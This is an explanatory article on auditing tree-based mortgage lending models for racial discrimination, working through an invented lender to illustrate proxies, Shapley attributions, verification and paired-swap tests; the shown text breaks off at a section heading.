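# Racial discrimination audits of tree-based mortgage lending models: how to detect when race drives loan denial

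## How a tree model denies a mortgage, and how race can enter

A racial discrimination audit of a mortgage lending model examines whether race influences which applicants a lender denies. In the US, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid lenders to discriminate by race, and lenders have used statistical models to judge applicants for most of the time since. Some of these models are decision trees, which judge an applicant through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Others are tree ensembles, which combine many trees into one score. Either kind can deny Black applicants more often than White applicants even when race is not an input.

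Audits usually start from the denial gap, which is the denial rate of one racial group minus that of White applicants, in percentage points. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that lenders denied about 18 percent of Black mortgage applicants and 8 percent of White applicants in 2018 and 2019. This gap alone does not show that race drove any of the denials. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to know where in the process race could have had an effect, which is easier to see by following one application through.

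### From the application to the decision

Most applications begin with a call, a visit or an online form. A loan officer, or a broker who works with several lenders, checks the person's credit score, records their stated income and savings, and suggests a loan program. Some people stop here because their score looks too low or their savings too small, and they may leave no application to audit.

Those who continue submit a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps complete the file but does not make the credit decision. Staff enter the application into an automated underwriting system (AUS), which recommends for or against a mortgage, and send the documents to a separate underwriting department.

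Three such systems handle the great majority of government-backed loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, run Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Loan Product Advisor (LPA), respectively. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans to borrowers with small down payments and lower credit scores, has a scorecard called TOTAL. DU is the most common. Its published risk factors include late payments, the share of available card credit in use, foreclosures, cash reserves, the type of property, and two ratios that appear in nearly every audit: DTI, debt payments as a share of income, and LTV, the loan as a share of the property's value. Race and neighborhood are not on the list because fair lending rules keep them out, as Bhutta and colleagues explain. Fannie Mae does not publish the algorithm, so outsiders don't know how DU combines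 these factors.

Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, write that no single factor determines DU's result, and that strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A strong file receives "Approve/Eligible", and a weaker one may receive "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". DU also changes often. The same article announced that Fannie Mae might update its risk assessment as many as four times a year from 2025, up from one or two. In November 2025 the company also dropped its minimum third-party credit score, and DU now measures credit risk with the company's own models instead, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*. An audit of DU from 2023 therefore describes a version that lenders no longer use.

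An underwriter makes the final decision and may overrule the automated system's recommendation. The underwriter may reject a file that passed if the income does not check out or the appraisal comes in low, or approve one that failed if, for instance, the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. Many lenders also add overlays, which are requirements stricter than the automated system's. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that laws and regulators still look for a responsible person behind the loan, so this human step is unlikely to disappear soon.

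Bhutta and colleagues write the system's recommendation as g(X, u), where X stands for the risk factors in federal mortgage records and u for those the records lack, such as cash reserves. They write the lender's decision as h(X\*, u, w, r) + e, where X\* is X after verification, w is anything that only the lender considers, r is race, and e is human error. Race is not an input to g. The law forbids lenders from using race in h, but nothing in the decision process itself prevents them from doing so.

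### How a tree grows, and how an ensemble adds up

A program chooses a decision tree's questions using a file of past loans, which records each borrower's details and whether they defaulted. It looks for the question that best separates the loans that defaulted from the rest. It tries every input and every possible cut point, and for each one it measures how mixed the two resulting groups are.

A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of loans in a group that defaulted. It is 0 when all or none of the loans defaulted and peaks at 0.5 when half did. If 100 of 1,000 loans defaulted, the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Suppose a cut at a credit score of 680 puts 700 loans with 28 defaults (4 percent) above the line and 300 loans with 72 defaults (24 percent) below it. The groups' impurities are about 0.077 and 0.365, and their average weighted by group size is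 about 0.163. A cut that left a 10 percent default rate on both sides would not reduce the impurity from 0.18.

The program keeps the cut that reduces impurity most and repeats the search inside each of the two groups. It stops when the groups become too small or further cuts would reduce impurity too little. Each final group, or leaf, has its own default rate, and the lender denies applicants in leaves whose default rate is above a limit it has chosen.

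Because the search runs separately inside each group, a tree can set one debt limit for some applicants and a different limit for others. Logistic regression, the older standard method, gives each factor one fixed weight unless the developer adds combinations by hand. This is probably the most important difference between the two methods for an auditor, because a rule that is especially hard on one group may sit several questions deep in a tree and barely change an average over all applicants.

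Single trees tend to be unstable and not very accurate, so developers combine them. In a random forest the program grows hundreds of trees, each from a random draw of the loans and with a random subset of the inputs on offer at each split, and then averages their predictions. Gradient-boosted trees, for which XGBoost is a widely used program, come one after another. The program starts with the average default rate, grows a small tree to predict the errors of that first guess, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the guess, and grows the next tree on the errors that remain. After M trees the score of applicant x is

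F(x) = F₀ + η[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)],

where F₀ is the starting value, each f is the output of one tree, and η is the fraction, often 0.1 or less. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns the score into a probability of default. With an average default rate of 10 percent, F₀ is about −2.2. If three trees, after shrinking, contribute +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1, the score is −1.4 and the probability about 20 percent. A lender with a cutoff of 15 percent denies this applicant.

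Random forests and XGBoost predict credit risk better than logistic regression, according to the *Review of theoretical advancements in AI/ML classification models for credit risk assessment*, but nobody can read them the way one reads a single tree. A model may split on location in forty of its five hundred trees, raising the score in some and lowering it in others. Some developers therefore impose monotonicity constraints, which stop the predicted risk from falling as, say, debt rises. These constraints make a model easier to interpret but may change its accuracy and who gets credit, so *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* compares XGBoost with and without them on data from Lending Club, an online consumer lender.

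### Where mortgage lenders use tree ensembles

Public evidence on mortgage lenders' use of tree models is thin, and some of it seems to conflict. *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, is the fullest recent account. It found that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems dominate the market and do not use AI to decide whether a loan is eligible for purchase, and that lenders do not widely use AI to make credit decisions on mortgages. Machine learning, which includes tree ensembles, did supply some inputs. Fannie Mae's system takes in property values from its machine-learning valuation models, and Freddie Mac's has used machine learning to summarize credit information since 2023.

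Freddie Mac (2025) itself announced in May 2025, in general terms, a version of LPA that included machine learning. Later that year it wrote that it had used machine learning to develop a new model supporting LPA, with a "strategic shift" in the criteria for accepting loans, and that the model had recently begun to power the system. GAO may have gathered its facts before that change, or the officials it interviewed may not count a fixed model as AI merely because machine learning helped to build it. A study from FHLBank San Francisco (2023), which drew on nearly 50 interviews, found no clear agreement in the industry on what "artificial intelligence" means. Freddie Mac's announcements do not name the kind of model, so whether LPA now contains a tree ensemble remains undisclosed.

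A tree model is more likely to be found in a lender's own system. Some lenders maintain private systems for loans they intend to keep, and some build or buy models to assess borrower risk, according to GAO. Evidence from credit more broadly supports this. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) reported that machine learning models were effectively deciding tens of thousands of consumer and small-business applications every week. In November 2025, ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, reported that ten of the 13 banks in its workshops used AI for credit scoring, mainly tree-based models. The supervisor warned against generalizing from so few banks, and its finding covers credit as a whole rather than mortgages specifically.

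Palfreyman (2026), in *Fannie, Freddie AI Rules Raise Stakes For Mortgage Lenders*, wrote that AI is embedded across the life of a loan, including underwriting. That need not contradict GAO, since software can help with underwriting, by reading pay stubs for example, without making the decision. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026) reports that since August 6, 2026, Fannie Mae has required lenders that sell it loans to follow a governance framework for AI and machine learning, which builds on earlier rules from Freddie Mac. Language models have begun to enter lending pipelines too, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026). None of these sources counts how many mortgage lenders use tree ensembles in underwriting, so an auditor should first ask what kind of model the lender runs.

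### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender decides mortgage applications with a single small tree that does not use race as an input. The tree first splits on credit score. An applicant with a score of at least 680 gets a loan unless their debt-to-income ratio (DTI) exceeds 50 percent. For an applicant below 680, the tree then splits on the property's location. If the property is in a part of the city called area Z, the lender denies the loan when DTI exceeds 36 percent. Elsewhere, the limit is 45 percent.

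The lender receives applications from 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people. Among them, 800 White applicants and 500 Black applicants have high scores. Five percent of the high scorers in each group have a DTI above 50. Among low scorers of each race, both inside and outside Z, 40 percent have a DTI of up to 36, 40 percent have a DTI above 36 and up to 45, and 20 percent have a DTI above 45. But 50 of the 200 White low scorers and 375 of the 500 Black low scorers are seeking mortgages on properties in Z.

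| Credit score | Property | DTI (percent) | Decision | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 or more | Anywhere | Up to 50 | Approve | 760 | 475 |
| 680 or more | Anywhere | Above 50 | Deny | 40 | 25 |
| Below 680 | In Z | Up to 36 | Approve | 20 | 150 |
| Below 680 | In Z | Above 36, up to 45 | Deny | 20 | 150 |
| Below 680 | In Z | Above 45 | Deny | 10 | 75 |
| Below 680 | Outside Z | Up to 36 | Approve | 60 | 50 |
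| Below 680 | Outside Z | Above 36, up to 45 | Approve | 60 | 50 |
| Below 680 | Outside Z | Above 45 | Deny | 30 | 25 |
| **All applicants** | | | | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| **Denials** | | | | **100 (10%)** | **275 (27.5%)** |

The denial gap is 17.5 percentage points.

### The routes by which race can matter

Race affects a lending decision most directly when it is an input to the model or when an underwriter considers it while weighing an excuse for a late payment. The invented tree does not use race as an input. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how financial institutions check their models. Many described a review of every input, and a former regulator recalled lists that sorted inputs into red (barred from models), yellow (needing more analysis) and green (clearly linked to credit). Many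 lenders also keep race data from the staff who build the models, but this does not stop an underwriter from considering race when overriding the model later.

Area Z, by contrast, is a proxy, an input that carries information about race and can stand in for it. The lender applies the same rule to everyone with a property there, but the stricter limit leads it to deny 150 Black and 20 White applicants whom it would have approved for a house outside Z. All of them have a DTI above 36 and up to 45. If the limit were 45 everywhere, the lender would deny 125 Black and 80 White applicants, and the gap would shrink from 17.5 points to 4.5.

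Z is a crude proxy, and a reviewer with a red list would probably catch it. Ensembles can contain subtler proxies. The reviews that Black and colleagues describe look for individual inputs that are highly correlated with race, but a tree combines inputs. Loan size, property type and length of credit history might together carry a good deal of information about race even if each carries little.

Race can also enter through the file of past loans. If the developer labels each old application with the lender's decision instead of the borrower's repayment, the program will reproduce those decisions, including any that underwriters made on racial grounds. GAO warns that training data may reflect redlining, the practice of withholding loans from minority neighborhoods. Repayment labels do not fully solve this problem, because a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. In the invented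 case, the split on Z could have come from a higher default rate there, or from loan officers who for years were harder on applicants from Z. The tree would look the same either way, so an auditor could not tell which by reading it.

A model can also be less accurate for one group. FinRegLab reported in 2021 that more than 50 million US adults lack the credit history that the most widely used scores require. Black, Hispanic and low-income consumers make up a disproportionate share of the people whom traditional models struggle to assess. When files are thin, people who would repay look the same as people who would not, and the program puts them in one leaf. If that leaf's default rate is above the cutoff, the lender denies all of them, including many good borrowers whom a fuller file would have identified. If the rate is just below the cutoff, everyone in the leaf gets a loan, including people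 who would not repay.

Real differences in recorded risk can also widen the gap. The last 4.5 points of the invented lender's gap come entirely from credit scores, since more Black applicants score below 680 and low scorers face a tighter debt limit wherever they buy. If low scorers do default more often, a carefully built model would show this part of the gap too. But discrimination in hiring can lead a person to miss payments on other debts, which lowers their score, as Bhutta and colleagues point out. An audit of the lender takes the score as given, so it doesn't measure that earlier harm.

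US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of race, openly or through a deliberate proxy. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient business justification. The split on Z could fall under either, depending on why the lender adopted it and whether it predicts default.

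### What an auditor may hold

Someone who has the model and its data can find the split on Z in the invented tree within a minute, and can retrain the model without location to see what changes. A lender's compliance staff can have this access, and so can government examiners. Black and colleagues explain that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other financial regulators have the power to inspect lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. The laws behind that power cover lenders but not companies that only sell them credit scores, so even an examiner may not see everything that goes into a decision.

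An auditor with query access can submit applications and see the decisions but cannot inspect the model, so they test it by varying one input at a time. Two files with a score of 650 and a DTI of 40, identical except that one house is in Z, would get opposite decisions. The difficulty is knowing what to vary, since an auditor who never thinks to change the address will not find the rule.

Researchers, journalists and advocacy groups usually have only records of past decisions, but mortgage lending records are unusually good. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report and publish loan-level information on applications. HMDA data have long included the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, the loan amount and purpose, and the property's census tract. Since 2018 they have also included credit score, DTI, combined LTV, and the name and output of any automated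 system the lender used. Lenders also report reasons for denial using nine standard codes. Lenders that made fewer than 500 ordinary closed-end mortgages in each of the previous two years need not report the newer items. The public data omit credit scores, so Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version.

Even the confidential version leaves out factors lenders consider, such as cash reserves, time in the current job and how well the applicant documented income. It also records the outcome of the whole process, so a denial may come from the model, an overlay or the underwriter. Comparing the automated system's recommendation with the final decision only partly separates these causes. For the invented lender, an auditor with the confidential file could notice that low scorers with a DTI of 40 got loans in some census tracts and not in others. The auditor would still have to infer whether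 a tree, an overlay or a loan officer caused the difference.

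## Reading the model itself: splits, proxies and feature attributions

An auditor with the lender's model can read its rules, run any applicant through them and calculate how far each input moved the result, so they do not have to infer whether a tree, an overlay or a loan officer treated two census tracts differently. An ensemble of several hundred trees requires special methods for this, and most of these methods establish less than their users tend to assume.

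### Following one denial

The invented lender denies a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 650, a DTI of 40 and a property in Z, because the score is below 680 and the DTI is above Z's limit of 36. A score of 680, a property outside Z or a DTI of 36 would each have reversed the decision.

Of the 310 low scorers whom the lender denied, 255 went down the Z branch. Location decided only 170 of those denials, the ones already counted. The other 85 applicants had a DTI above 45, and the lender would have denied them anywhere in the city. Even in a single tree, then, the auditor has to check what would have happened on the other branch before concluding that a split mattered.

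In an ensemble of 500 trees with six levels each, an applicant follows one path through each tree and passes through up to 3,000 splits in total. Each path ends in a leaf with a small number, and the denial depends on the sum of all 500 numbers, so no single leaf shows the reason for it. The effect of a split on location also depends on the other splits along the same path.

Counting how often the model splits on location doesn't help much either, because forty splits that each move the score by 0.001 matter less than one that moves it by 0.5. Another shortcut is to train a single small tree to imitate the ensemble's decisions and read that tree instead. The small tree shows the model's general behavior fairly well, but it can easily miss a rule that affects only a few percent of applicants, and the auditor may be looking for exactly such a rule.

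### Predicting race from the inputs

To test for proxies, an auditor can train a new model to predict each applicant's race from the inputs the lender uses, without using the lending decisions. A common measure of how well the model predicts race is the AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen Black applicant as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White applicant. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

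Among the invented lender's low scorers, location alone predicts race with an AUC of 0.75. Three quarters of the Black low scorers and one quarter of the White ones want a property in Z. So in 56 percent of Black-White pairs only the Black applicant wants a property in Z, and in 6 percent only the White applicant does. The remaining pairs are ties, which count half. DTI alone gives an AUC of 0.5 because it has the same distribution in both groups.

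A tree ensemble is a good choice for this race-predicting model because it can detect combinations of inputs that a review of one input at a time misses. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, simulates borrowers to show an extreme case of a proxy. Members of the disadvantaged group get ZIP codes 0 to 14 and everyone else gets 15 to 49, so a single split at 15 recovers group membership perfectly, even though ZIP code plays no part in the formula that determines who defaults.

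A high AUC means that the inputs to the lender's model contain information about race, though the model may not use it. The test also cannot separate suspicious inputs from sound ones. Half of the invented lender's Black applicants and a fifth of its White applicants have credit scores below 680, so the split at that score has an AUC of 0.65 in the full pool. That result alone does not justify dropping credit scores from the model. To judge whether an input is suspicious, an auditor has to account for the risk that it legitimately measures.

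### Taking out the legitimate part

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose the input accountability test as a way to do this. They later reworked the paper as *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020). They start from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that set a minimum height and weight because it wanted strong guards. Height is correlated with strength, but imperfectly. In their example of twelve applicants, everyone who was strong enough but too short was a woman, and everyone who was tall enough but too weak was a man.

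The test needs a target, meaning the quality that the business may legitimately select for. For a prison guard this is strength, and for a borrower it is creditworthiness. The auditor regresses the input on the target,

inputᵢ = a + α × targetᵢ + εᵢ,

and keeps the residual ε, the part of the input that the target does not explain. If ε is correlated with race, the input penalizes members of one group who are as creditworthy as anyone else, and Bartlett and colleagues would remove it from the model. An imperfect input can still pass. In their example a measure of muscle mass misjudges some applicants' strength, but it misjudges men and women equally.

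Location in the invented tree is a yes-or-no input, so the regression estimates each low scorer's chance of being in Z. If the target is whether a borrower defaulted, the regression produces only two predictions, one for people who defaulted and one for people who repaid, and these can differ by at most 100 percentage points. The share of Black low scorers in Z is 50 points higher than the share of White low scorers. For default to explain that whole difference, the default rate of Black low scorers would have to be at least 50 points higher than that of White low scorers. No plausible set of mortgages has a gap that large, so location fails the test.

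A low credit score fails by the same arithmetic. The shares of Black and White applicants below 680 differ by 30 percentage points, so the score passes only if their default rates differ by at least 30 points. It fails because the test's target, whether a loan defaulted, is a noisy measure of risk, since most risky borrowers repay. Bartlett and colleagues warn about this kind of measurement error and recommend running the test with several targets, such as an estimate of creditworthiness based on borrowers' cash flow. A credit score could pass against a good estimate of each person's risk, and so could location if it tracked individual risk. A result from this test therefore means little unless the auditor reports how they measured the target.

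A badly chosen target can also hide bias. Bartlett and colleagues cite a health insurer's algorithm that used the cost of care to gauge how sick patients were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs for the same illness, so the error in the target was correlated with race, and a test against cost could have missed it. A mortgage servicer that was quicker to record defaults in Z would cause the same problem.

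In a very large file, even a trivial correlation between ε and race is statistically significant, so the size of the correlation is more informative than its p-value. The test also examines inputs one at a time, which is a limitation for tree models. Bartlett and colleagues suggest repeating it on transformed versions of the inputs but leave combinations of inputs largely unexplored. An auditor could treat each leaf as a yes-or-no input and test it. This is easy for the six leaves of the invented tree, but an ensemble may have tens of thousands of leaves, and many would fail the test by chance.

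### Dividing one decision among the inputs

Both of these tests examine inputs without measuring how heavily the model relies on them. Shapley values measure this by dividing a prediction among the inputs, much as cooperative game theory divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for computing them, has become the dominant way to explain individual predictions, according to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). US lenders can use it to help identify the main reasons for a denial, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give declined applicants (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, 2023).

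Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's values and all other inputs vary as they do in some comparison group. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change when i joins.

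This example again uses the applicant in Z with a DTI of 40, and counts a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. The comparison group is all 700 low scorers. The lender denies 310 of them, so the baseline is 0.443. Because everyone in the group has a low score, only location and DTI are left to explain this applicant's denial, and they can be considered in only two orders.

- **Location, then DTI.** With the property fixed in Z and DTI free to vary, the denial rate is 0.600, because 60 percent of low scorers have a DTI above 36. Fixing DTI at 40 makes denial certain. Location adds 0.157 and DTI adds 0.400.
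- **DTI, then location.** With DTI fixed at 40 and location free to vary, the denial rate is 0.607, because 425 of the 700 low scorers are in Z. Fixing the property in Z makes denial certain. DTI adds 0.164 and location adds 0.393.

Averaging the two orders gives contributions of 0.275 for location and 0.282 for DTI, which add up to 1 with the baseline. DTI's contribution is slightly larger, so a lender that ranked its reasons this way would list debt first in the denial letter.

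The result depends on the comparison group. If the applicant is compared only with the 200 White low scorers, the baseline is 0.300, location contributes 0.525 and DTI contributes 0.175. Few White low scorers are in Z, so being there accounts for much more of the denial in this comparison. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor has to say which comparison group they used and should probably show results for more than one.

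### From one applicant to a racial gap

Each applicant's contributions add up to their own result minus the shared baseline. The averages for a group therefore add up in the same way, and the gap between two groups splits exactly into one piece per input:

gap = Σ (average φᵢ among Black applicants − average φᵢ among White applicants).

Among the invented lender's low scorers, the denial rate is 0.500 for Black applicants and 0.300 for White applicants. With all low scorers as the comparison group, location contributes +0.057 on average for Black applicants and −0.143 for White applicants, a difference of 0.200. DTI contributes zero on average in both groups. Location therefore accounts for the whole 20-point gap among low scorers, even though DTI contributed more to the individual denial. An auditor who read only denial letters would have seen a good deal about debt and might have missed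 the effect of location.

For an ensemble, software usually computes contributions to the score F rather than to the decision, so the breakdown applies to the gap in average scores. This can mislead, because an input may widen that gap among applicants far from the cutoff without changing anyone's outcome. The breakdown also doesn't show whether an input's contribution is justified, but it identifies the inputs that account for the gap, which are the ones worth testing for input accountability.

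Averages over the full sample can also hide unfairness in one segment. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes two studies that used Shapley methods to measure how much race influences models of mortgage rejection in HMDA data. Agarwal and co-authors concluded in 2023 that a random forest was fairer than logistic regression. Babaei and co-authors reported in 2025 that the random forest appeared fair in the full sample, but that both models were unfair for large loans.

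### Two versions of TreeSHAP

With 20 inputs there are about a million sets S, and the auditor needs values for thousands of applicants. TreeSHAP makes the computation feasible by using the structure of the trees. It has two versions, which differ in how they handle an input outside S.

The path-dependent version follows both branches whenever it reaches a split on an input outside S, and weights each branch by the share of training loans that went that way. It needs only the trees and the loan counts stored in them. The interventional version takes a background sample of applicants, replaces only their values for the inputs in S with those of the applicant being explained, runs them through the model and averages the results. The calculation for the applicant in Z used the interventional version, with all low scorers as the background.

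Path-dependent TreeSHAP can mislead because its attributions depend on the tree's structure as well as its decisions. Suppose the invented lender's low-score branch began with a split on race and then applied the same rules on location and DTI on both sides. Changing an applicant's race would never change a decision, but for a Black applicant in Z with a DTI of 40, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives race a contribution of 0.043. With only race in S, the algorithm follows just the Black side, where three quarters of the training loans are in Z and the average denial rate is 0.500 instead of 0.443, so it attributes to race an effect that comes from location.

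| Calculation for the same applicant | Baseline | Race | Location | DTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own tree, compared with all low scorers | 0.443 | Not an input | 0.275 | 0.282 |
| Lender's own tree, compared with White low scorers | 0.300 | Not an input | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Tree with a needless split on race, path-dependent | 0.443 | 0.043 | 0.218 | 0.296 |
| Tree with a needless split on race, interventional | 0.443 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.282 |

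The flaw in this contrived example is general. Filom and colleagues constructed two decision trees that compute the same function and showed that path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the inputs differently in each. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) presents two trees with identical predictions in which the same input gets attributions of opposite sign. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption in the branch weights that the inputs a tree splits on are independent of the others. An input that no tree splits on always gets zero, so an input can get false credit only if at least one tree splits on it. This happens easily in a large ensemble, where one tree can add a little to the score based on some input and a later tree can subtract it.

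The interventional version has no such problem, because an input that never changes the output gets zero however the trees are structured. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a different weakness. The method mixes one person's values with another's, which creates applicants who may never exist, such as someone with a score of 790 and another person's late payments. The training data had nobody like that, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary. The method also needs a large background sample to be accurate, and the computing time grows with the sample. It still seems the better choice for an audit, since the question is what the lender's model does with its inputs.

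Neither version reveals anything about race when race is not an input, because the software computes no value for it, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* notes. The SHAP report would lack a value for race whether or not the lender redlines. The auditor has to bring in the race data separately and compare the groups.

### Proving that an input never changes a decision

Unlike Shapley values, which describe the applicants in a sample, verification software can cover every possible applicant to a tree-based model. The path to a leaf is a list of ranges, such as a credit score below 680 and a DTI above 36, which together form a box. In an ensemble, an applicant ends up in one leaf of every tree, and the overlap of those boxes is also a box. Everyone inside it gets the same score from the model, and the number of boxes is finite, though it may be very large.

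*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) illustrates this with a three-tree loan model whose inputs are income, race and age. The trees have three, four and two leaves, so there are at most 24 combinations of leaves. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and age 40 gets outputs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which sum to 2.27 and convert to a probability of 0.91. Every other applicant with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age under 50 gets the same outputs and probability.

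To check for discrimination, the software looks for two applicants who match on everything except race but fall in boxes with different decisions. Zhao and colleagues give this search to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If the solver finds a pair, the auditor has a concrete example, and if it proves that the conditions cannot all hold, no such pair exists. In the invented tree, with location as the protected input instead of race, the search would return the only region where location decides the outcome, a score below 680 with a DTI above 36 and up to 45.

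Early work on this used very small models. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) analyzed random forests of 5 to 13 trees and produced readable conditions under which a person's sex provably makes no difference to the prediction. On US census data, the analysis could not rule out an effect of sex for 0.3 to 1.4 percent of real people in the test set, compared with 11 to 35 percent of randomly generated inputs. Because the share of possible inputs affected can differ greatly from the share of actual applicants affected, auditors should ask which of the two a verification report gives.

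Zhao and colleagues tested larger XGBoost models, each with 50 trees of depth 3, on five standard datasets, none of which concerned mortgages. When all other inputs had to match exactly, run times ranged from under 0.1 seconds to 226 seconds. Changing race never altered the census model's predictions. The software established this almost instantly, probably because the trees made little or no use of race. In a model of criminal reoffending, changing race altered the prediction for nearly 3 percent of possible inputs, and the run took 34 seconds. The longest run tested race in a model trained on law students' records, where changing race altered the prediction for under 0.1 percent of possible inputs. When numerical inputs could also differ by up to a tenth of their range, the slowest run took 557 seconds.

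Computation time rises steeply with model size, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially as trees are added and the work depends on the number of pairs of boxes. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, counted the regions in which changing one input shifts the score by more than a set amount, for ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Their tool finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases within 30 minutes each, and the next best finished 721. Fewer than half of the runs finished once a model had more than 400 distinct cut points. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that random forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as boosted trees in a related test of whether small changes to inputs alter a prediction. An exact count for a lender's model with several hundred deep trees may be out of reach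 for now, although finding a single example of unequal treatment is easier than counting them all. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, worked on faster exact checks whose examples stay close to real data, since a pair of impossible applicants is weak evidence about a lender.

A proof of this kind does not rule out proxies. The invented tree passes for race because race is not an input, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same decision, yet the denial gap is still 17.5 points. The auditor can name location as the protected input, as above, but has to suspect it first. Protecting every input that carries information about race would not work either, because credit score would be on that list, and a lender's model is supposed to give different decisions to people with different credit scores. Verification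 is most useful for ruling out direct use of a protected characteristic and for mapping every case in which one suspicious input changes the decision, but it cannot settle whether that input belongs in the model.

### When the explanation comes from the lender

Many auditors receive these results from the lender or its vendor instead of running the methods themselves, and explanations can be manipulated to make a model look fairer than it is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a research review, describes experiments in which SHAP and a similar method gave apparently fair reasons for models that discriminated, with little loss of accuracy. It also covers a proof that such deception remains possible when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations without inspecting the model.

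Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that ordinary choices in preparing data, such as how to group ages into ranges, can lower an input's apparent importance while the explanation stays about as faithful to the model. A lender could make such a choice for convenience and then report in good faith that a sensitive input hardly matters. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that when several explanations of a credit model are available, the choice among them can leave a bank mistakenly believing it is fair.

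An auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations can in principle check one against the other, but this takes a lot of data. Two applicants with the same explanation and different decisions would expose an inconsistency, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows that a small sample may contain no such pairs. It is much better to obtain the model and calculate each feature's contribution independently, with a background sample the auditor has chosen. The auditor should also confirm that the file they received is the model the lender used, by running a few months of old applications through it and comparing the results with the recommendations recorded at the time.

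## Experiments: swapped applicants and planted bias

An auditor who cannot open a lender's model, or who distrusts the explanation that came with it, can submit the same application twice with one attribute changed and compare the two decisions. This can show how that lender's model responds to that attribute. Researchers can also add a known bias to past lending records, train a model on them and measure how much of the bias the model reproduces. This second experiment does not test any particular lender, but it lets researchers check audits and repairs against a known answer.

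### Swapping one attribute

The auditor copies a real application, changes one attribute in the copy and submits both. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, any difference between the two decisions comes from that attribute. After many applications, the auditor has four kinds of pairs: approved both times, denied both times, denied only in version A, and denied only in version B.

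Only the pairs with different decisions carry information about the attribute. Let b be the number denied only in version A and c the number denied only in version B. If the attribute made no systematic difference, b and c would be about equal, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

By chance alone, this value exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. The approximation is poor when few decisions change, and it is then better to calculate the probability directly. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, used a version called the mid-p test:

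p = 2 Σ C(n, i) 0.5ⁿ − C(n, k) 0.5ⁿ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

Here n is b + c, k is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from n. If five decisions change, all in the same direction, p is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

Swapping the race of all 2,000 applicants to the invented lender changes no decisions, so b and c are both zero. This shows that the tree does not use race directly, which is useful to an outsider who can submit applications but cannot see the tree. The result does not rule out a proxy for race or bias by the underwriter.

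The auditor then submits every application once with the property in area Z and once with it elsewhere. The decision changes for all 280 low scorers with a DTI above 36 but no higher than 45, and for nobody else. The lender denies the version in Z each time, so b is 280, c is 0 and χ² is 280. The lender would deny 24.25 percent of applicants if every property were in Z and 10.25 percent if none were.

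The second swap proves that location by itself causes denials, but not why the lender treats Z differently. Its count of 280 also includes 110 applicants whom the rule has not harmed, since they want a property outside Z and got their loans. The other 170 lost a loan because of the address.

### Counting changes and weighing their direction

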